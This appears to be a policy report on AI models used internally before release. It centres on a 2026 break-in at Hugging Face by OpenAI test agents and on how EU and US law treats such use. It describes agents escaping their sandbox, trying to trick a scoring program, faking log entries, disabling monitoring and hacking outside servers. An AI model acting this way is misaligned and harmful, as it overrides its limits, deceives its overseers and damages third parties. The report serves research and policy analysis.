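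Selection also affects the repair times. An average of the years in the table would be too short because it leaves out the gaps that are still open. The table may also miss gaps that lawmakers closed so early that nobody recorded them as failures. The REACH regulation, for example, extended European registration duties to chemicals that a company makes and uses on its own site. It attracted far less attention as a repair of an in-house gap than the Seveso Directive did, partly because it was not named after an accident.

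## How do AI developers use models before or without releasing them?

By the time an AI company releases a model, its staff may have been using it for weeks or months to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out for about a week.

### From first use to release

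According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), companies usually deploy a new model internally for safety testing and further development before deciding whether to release it. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. Six weeks is short compared with the decades of GenX discharges at Fayetteville Works, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

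Developers use some models only for research. One example is the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but OpenAI never intended to release it, and only a small number of staff used it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities.

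Most in-house work now goes through agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave an unusually detailed account of this work. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day that a person worked, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 days. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. (These figures compare hours, not results.)

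In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they also did much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, though high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them.

### How internal versions differ from released ones

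A company can run a model in-house with different protections than it uses in its released products. When customers use GPT-5.6 Sol, separate programs called classifiers try to block dangerous requests. OpenAI's released products also have standing instructions for the model and an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions. None of these protections applied in the internal hacking tests that led to the break-in.

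OpenAI left the classifiers off to measure its models' full capabilities and decide which safeguards a released version would need. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise the computer systems around it during such a test. Using the standard ChatGPT set-up could cut that rate more than a hundredfold, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

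The internal agents also had more resources. OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They worked inside the company's research network, where they shared a software library and a password for it.

Developers supervise some in-house use more closely. Before the incident, OpenAI was already using automatic monitors to check the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run the monitors on these tests.

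In-house restrictions can also be tighter than those on released products. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the restrictions did little to reduce total research computing.

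### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The best outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, ending in late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

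METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on the method. Other analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

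METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration in progress to AI. A company can also speed up progress by buying more chips, but METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Even so, the assessment told the public more than Anthropic had in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a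 central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is crossed when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had crossed it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed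 the company's early warning threshold.

Simpler measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not show that research increased eightfold. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Staff surveys are not much better. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to judge such things accurately.

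OpenAI measured something narrower, which is how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. It published new figures in November in a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed these shares of tasks without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
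|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by task, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Some researchers were still spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

These estimates come from real work rather than a controlled test. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. The researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate could rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers have learned what agents are good at, or it could understate the improvement if they have chosen more ambitious tasks.

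People still give the models a lot of direction. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Its security staff had detected and stopped the intrusion and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

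OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer checking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about strange activity in OpenAI's research network led it to investigate. On 20 July, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them matched credentials it had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

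The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which they must break into software through specified flaws. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another, but starting on 8 July they got around both barriers. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also misused accounts belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

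OpenAI had several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software library. It took the library offline, fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted the hacking tests two days later. The people leading the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Knight Capital's staff also overlooked early warnings about Power Peg.

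OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at the company's offices, where the researchers analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal-only research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

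OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had been looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of starting the message board, but their written reasoning assumed that the program would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

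Impossible tasks made this worse. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents refused to take part and called the hacking unethical in their reasoning. But of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates, agreed on its questions, and could redact confidential details. The questions did not cover the company's security measures or its response. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had faked entries in at least 7% of the records, though the fakes the researchers found were only small tests. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not want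 to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, which affected some choices in drafting their report.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be partly hindsight, because the company improved the monitors for its review using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks.

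### Which risks need no release?

Harm to outsiders is the risk with the clearest evidence, since the agents attacked Hugging Face's servers even though Hugging Face had no part in the test. The agents were taking a test rather than doing useful work for their developer, so this was not strictly internal deployment. They had also started leaving messages for one another during training, before the test. METR's earlier essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had warned that AI agents could misbehave during training as well as in internal use.

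It is hard to say how common such incidents are. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes two other cases. When a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message, it went further than asked and found a way onto the wider internet. Another unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and by July OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures. The others may have had none, or may have not disclosed them.

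The case for worrying about theft rests more on argument. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. METR points out that a company can end the risks of internal use by switching a model off, but remains exposed to theft as long as it keeps the weights. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network and reached credentials for a service that stores secrets. This is evidence of weak security inside the network, but not evidence that anyone could have taken a model.

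METR's concern about insiders is also an argument rather than a record of cases. METR warns that employees could misuse a powerful model before the public knows it exists, and that testing it just before release would come too late to prevent this. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that companies report warning signs of insider threats to regulators confidentially.

A flawed model could also damage its successors, for example by writing faulty code for their training or generating bad training data. The evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI found that agents communicated without permission increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the internal-only model. The company had unintentionally left the message board open to agents during training, so a flaw in the research environment, rather than one passed on by an earlier model, may have shaped the model's behaviour. Wijk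 and colleagues did not investigate whether the internal-only model would have contributed to OpenAI's products. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the model and other models derived from it.

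## Do current AI laws cover models that only their developer uses?

OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face in July 2026. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to such a model. California's law on frontier AI applies to internal use, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, mainly because the harm was too small.

### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

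The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained program, and a system combines a model with what people need to use it, such as an interface, software tools and access to other computers. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to a company that places a system on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU. For a general-purpose model, the article mentions only placing it on the market.

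The EU AI Act fairly clearly covers in-house use of a system. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union" for its intended purpose, so a US company would put a coding agent into service by giving it to engineers in a Dublin office. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds that the Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. If the company ran the agent only in California but sent its research results to Dublin, the Act might still apply. The company could probably avoid all three provisions by keeping both the agent and its results away from staff in the EU.

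However, bringing a system under the Act often adds few duties. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants but not writing code for an AI company. The duties that deal with dangerous capabilities, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, fall under the rules on general-purpose models, so the narrower trigger for those rules matters more for frontier developers.

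Two provisions seem to put an internal-only model outside those rules. Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties for general-purpose models should begin once a model is on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, combines the two and concludes that the Act has a structural gap for unreleased models because its drafters were thinking of finished models.

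Recital 97 also supplies the best argument for coverage. It would work like this:

1. A company trains a general-purpose model. The Act does not yet apply.
2. The company connects the model to a code editor and its own servers, which makes it part of a system.
3. Engineers in the company's EU office start using the system, so the company has put it into service.
4. Under Recital 97, a model that a company has built into its own system in this way "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for general-purpose models now apply.

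Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than the alternatives, and Kwon and Casper adopt it. It would apply to most internal models that do useful work, because a model without tools or access to other computers can do very little.

But the same recital says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. A model that only answers staff questions about holiday allowances would presumably be exempt. A model that writes much of the code for the company's next product looks essential to that product, though the company could argue that its engineers would have written the code without it, only more slowly. OpenAI's research-only model is harder to classify, because nobody outside the company has established whether it would have contributed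 to a product. Pistillo mentions the exception only in a footnote, although it is probably the strongest objection to the argument from Recital 97.

The EU's Court of Justice accepts that a recital can help interpret a rule but does not allow it to override the rule. If judges thought that Article 2(1) plainly excluded models in internal use, Recital 97 could not bring them into scope.

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give some support to the view that EU law covers models that only their developer uses. They list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Given Recital 97 of the AI Act, this probably means processes that are essential to a product or that affect people's rights.

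Pistillo also makes a broader argument from the Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which is supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity". Another EU regulation defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business. On this reading, almost any business use of a company's own model would count as making it available. Pistillo concedes that this reading would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. It also conflicts with the *Blue Guide*, which requires a transfer between at least two persons.

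Finally, Pistillo argues that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act would then cover an internal system built on a narrow model but not one built on a more capable general-purpose model. That is a good reason to amend the Act, but weaker evidence that it already covers internal models.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, called it an open question whether the Act covers models that only their developer uses. Nine months later, Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) warned companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope, but said only that the Act may apply to them.

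### The exclusions for research and defence

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research interprets this exclusion as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external, which would include planning, training and fine-tuning. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

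The hacking test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit the exclusion in Article 2(8), at least for the internal-only model. OpenAI meant to keep the test isolated, so it was not planning a real-world trial, even though the agents reached real servers. But a few OpenAI staff also used the model. If any of that use counted as putting a system into service in the EU, the exclusion no longer applied to the model.

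Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ..." Unlike the exemption in Article 2(8), it continues to apply after a system or model is put into service. It could be very wide for a company that uses AI internally mainly for research.

Pistillo argues that the Act's exemption for scientific research is narrow. The words "specifically" and "sole" rule out a general coding agent that researchers happen to use. Recital 25 separates scientific research from product-oriented research, which remains subject to the Act once a system is in service. The Act does not define either kind, so Pistillo borrows from the REACH regulation on chemicals. REACH limits scientific research to less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, and treats work to develop a product or improve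 a production process separately. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small, contained experiment, such as training a model to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault, but not an agent that helps build the next commercial model.

The comparison with chemicals helps, but other EU laws suggest a different reading. The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation says scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded work. If the Commission or a court used that definition, much of what AI companies do internally might qualify, as long as a system had no other purpose. Apollo Research accepts that the Commission could include research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider.

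Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A private developer could therefore run a system solely for a defence ministry without following the Act. If the developer also used the system for civilian work, the exclusion would no longer apply. The American exemption for nuclear weapons plants, by contrast, depended largely on who ran the site.

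### What the EU can require

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks signatories to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release, and to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must consider the ability to automate AI research as one source of risk. They must also describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

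These commitments can cover the months when a company uses a model internally before selling it. If the company never sells the model, the commitments add nothing unless the Act already applies, because the code cannot extend the Act's scope.

Regulators would also learn less about an internal-only model under the code. Kwon and Casper point out that companies must send a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which the code describes as high-level. Signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk and judge whether a change, such as giving a model new tools, is important enough to require an updated report.

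Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 29 August the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first formal requests for information. Huxiu reports that the requests concerned systemic risk and went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission can at least request information while the scope of the rules is still disputed.

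Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", under the article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines serious incidents to include a death, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). The code also calls for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches.

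OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. This case is easier partly because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If every agent had run on a model that only OpenAI used, the company could have argued that the reporting duty did not apply.

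### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It has several triggers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

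The law defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Before or when it deploys a new model, a developer must publish a report covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments in the report. A developer that never deploys a model does not have to publish such a report on it.

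Other duties do cover internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

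The framework must describe how a company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper criticise this last phrase. The law does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. The daily use of agents across OpenAI's research organisation is extensive by any ordinary standard, but it is less clear whether use by only a few researchers would count.

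The ambiguity matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because the law uses "extensively" only in that one requirement. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries to the state apply to any amount of "internal use."

A bigger weakness is that the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments. A company has to summarise "any assessment" it makes, so a company that looks less carefully for risks has less to report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments can encourage companies to skip them or do them badly. California can sue a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, but a vague framework is easy to follow. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

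The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Their reports could reveal internal problems that a company leaves out of its summaries. The protection does not help if those employees have not noticed the problem, as happened for days at OpenAI in July.

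### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026. Kwon and Casper examined it in January, before the amendment, and found that it treated internal use almost exactly as California's law does. It used the same definition of "deploy", required the same regular summaries and also left "extensively" undefined. But it gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and required large developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. It lacked California's whistleblower protections and covered only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

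Illinois followed with SB 315. According to Huxiu, it explicitly makes development a trigger, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment. Huxiu describes internal-use assessments and annual outside audits as indirect ways of supervising what happens before deployment. California's law does not require such audits. An auditor could look at a company's records as well as its summaries, which would address one of the main problems with relying on self-reporting.

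Kwon and Casper describe three gaps in the rules they studied. First, it is unclear whether the rules cover internal systems. Second, the rules check AI systems at fixed points, although internal systems can change continuously. Third, regulators know much less than developers about what is happening inside a company.

Suppose a developer assesses a system in January. Throughout February, it retrains the system on its own code and connects it to new tools. Each change is small, but by March the system can do far more than it could in January. The California and New York laws let the company decide when changes are large enough to require new disclosures, so it may say nothing until its next quarterly summary is due. Quarterly reports are still much more frequent than the inspections that laboratories and chemical plants usually receive, so the content of the summaries is a bigger problem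 than their timing. The state doesn't receive the test results behind a summary, and neither law gives it an independent way to check the summary's accuracy.

Registration would solve only a small part of the problem. Kwon and Casper note that a regulator cannot demand information from a company it does not know about. That worry is reasonable in general, but California can probably find the few AI developers with revenue above $500 million without a register. It is much harder for the state to learn which models those companies run internally, and New York's register does not list those models either.

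California also exempts the summaries from public records requests and requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to staff with a specific need to see them. The law expressly allows the state to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. Secrecy protects companies from thieves and competitors, but Arnold and Llerena point out that these summaries may be especially relevant to national security and that a state agency often lacks the expertise to act on them.

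### Why SB 53 did not require a report of the break-in

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois define the term the same way. An event qualifies if it meets any one of the definition's four parts.

| Part of the definition | The break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it causes death or bodily injury | No known theft of weights, and no injuries |
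| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was injured |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Doubtful, mainly because of the last condition |

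The definition does not mention deployment, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Widening the meaning of "deploy" to include in-house use would therefore not have made the break-in reportable.

The exception for evaluations was probably not the obstacle either. It excludes deception only when an evaluation was designed to elicit it, which is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, and as Arnold and Llerena point out, nothing suggests that OpenAI designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

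When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had used "deceptive techniques". The evidence that they had became stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents had tried to learn how to trick the scoring program and had faked some entries in their own records. A lawyer could still dispute whether a program can deceive anyone, or whether these tricks were what defeated OpenAI's controls.

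That leaves the harm threshold, which rules out three parts of the definition directly and affects the fourth because a "catastrophic risk" must involve the same number of casualties or amount of damage. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but they did not do enough damage to meet the threshold, and it is debatable whether a limited break-in shows that a far worse one has become materially more likely.

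State officials took a similar view, saying that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. If the incident had met the threshold, OpenAI could have complied by giving little more than a date, the reason it qualified and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, far less than the company told the public in its voluntary reports.

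A high threshold has some justification, because AI models often cheat on tests and an agency with few technical staff could not do much with thousands of reports of minor misbehaviour. But with a threshold of death or injury, the state may hear about a dangerous kind of failure only after it has hurt someone, when newspapers would probably have reported it anyway.

### OpenAI's request and the lawsuits

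On 21 August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's controls.

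This definition would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because it does not require injuries or a billion dollars of damage. It would not cover an incident that stayed inside the developer's own network, even one as serious as the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's research network on 19 July. Under OpenAI's proposal, the cybersecurity requirements would cover such an incident, rather than incident monitoring. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, so the proposal would affect other companies too.

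Without waiting for an amendment, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to keep all its records of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). One of these offices apparently assumed that the model was already public, since the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the incident started when OpenAI "released" an experimental model.

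On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public authorities to act against a public nuisance. Neither law was written for AI or depends on whether a company has released a product.

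The state alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. It says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards for its experiments and tested the models in a flawed environment, after assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

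The suit also refers to OpenAI's later report, in October, that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This looks closer to the fourth part of SB 53's definition than the break-in does, because it directly concerns a developer's monitoring. To qualify, it would still have to involve deception and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

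General laws can fill a gap when a specific law does not apply, but the state has to prove its case in court after the event, and other developers cannot be sure what the law requires of them until a judge rules. California has not yet proven its allegations. If it wins, every developer in the state will have a reason to improve its internal testing, whether or not the legislature changes SB 53.

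Criminal law is even harder to apply to such incidents. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law applies whether or not a model has been deployed, but it generally covers people who intentionally break into computers, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack on Hugging Face.

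### Federal proposals

The most relevant federal bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress on 29 September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy to look for dangers such as a model escaping human control. Developers of advanced AI systems for use in interstate or foreign commerce would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights, which is much more than any of the three states requires.

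The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system, or providing access to it, "outside the custody of the developer", and prohibits companies from deploying a system unless they have complied. Kwon and Casper find that a company that trained a very large model only to automate its own research would arguably have to take part in the evaluations, but the ban on deployment would give it no reason to, because it was not planning to release the model. The Department of Energy would also need to know that the model existed before it could ask for the weights.

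The bill was still only a proposal when Kwon and Casper reviewed it in January 2026. Since then the Trump administration has set up a framework for AI models without a new statute. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a licensing system in practice. As of mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a developer needed the government's approval to use a model it did not plan to release.

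## How well do the historical cases fit frontier AI?

Advocates of rules on internal deployment often point to the history of other technologies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A technology can harm outsiders even if its maker never releases it.
2. Deployment-triggered rules do not apply to a technology that its maker only uses in-house.
3. Such gaps usually stay open until there is a disaster.
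4. Frontier AI has the features that made the earlier gaps dangerous.

They conclude that lawmakers should extend the rules to internal deployment now. That conclusion holds only if the new rules would do more good than harm, which many critics dispute.

### Can unreleased AI harm outsiders?

GenX and methyl isocyanate both harmed people who had never bought anything from the plants that made them. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI can similarly harm outsiders. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note, explains that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own hacking tests and found that its models had also entered the systems of three other organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some tests connected. Two of the three organisations had not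 noticed the intrusions.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret because it could include anything from minor breaches of a test's rules to incidents like the Hugging Face one. In-house AI can clearly harm outsiders, but no known incident has injured anyone, let alone caused a disaster like Bhopal. We cannot estimate the likelihood of such a disaster from the historical cases, because those in which nothing went wrong mostly went unrecorded.

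### Do the rules leave a gap, and does it last?

A rule triggered only by release misses in-house use, but few of the new AI laws work that way. Maheshwari and colleagues describe three regulatory frameworks that already require developers to manage the risks of internal use and report on them. The remaining gaps are mostly in detail and verification.

Stix and colleagues reviewed seven sectors and focused on pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where accidents can spread quickly and be hard to reverse. They emphasise that regulators in these sectors oversee some uses before sale. But they looked for cases with such oversight, so their examples show that it is possible, not that it is common or that it works.

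Kwon and Casper instead emphasise the assumptions that AI law shares with product law. They infer from the content of AI laws that AI law inherited these assumptions, but they do not trace how lawmakers wrote those laws. The inference is plausible for rules that require a report before release, but California's and New York's separate duties on internal use suggest that lawmakers had already begun to drop the assumptions.

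GenX doesn't fit either reading well. It escaped review through a by-product exemption rather than a sale trigger. This happened in one of the sectors that Stix and colleagues recommend as a model. The breadth of any research exemption for AI may therefore matter as much as the trigger.

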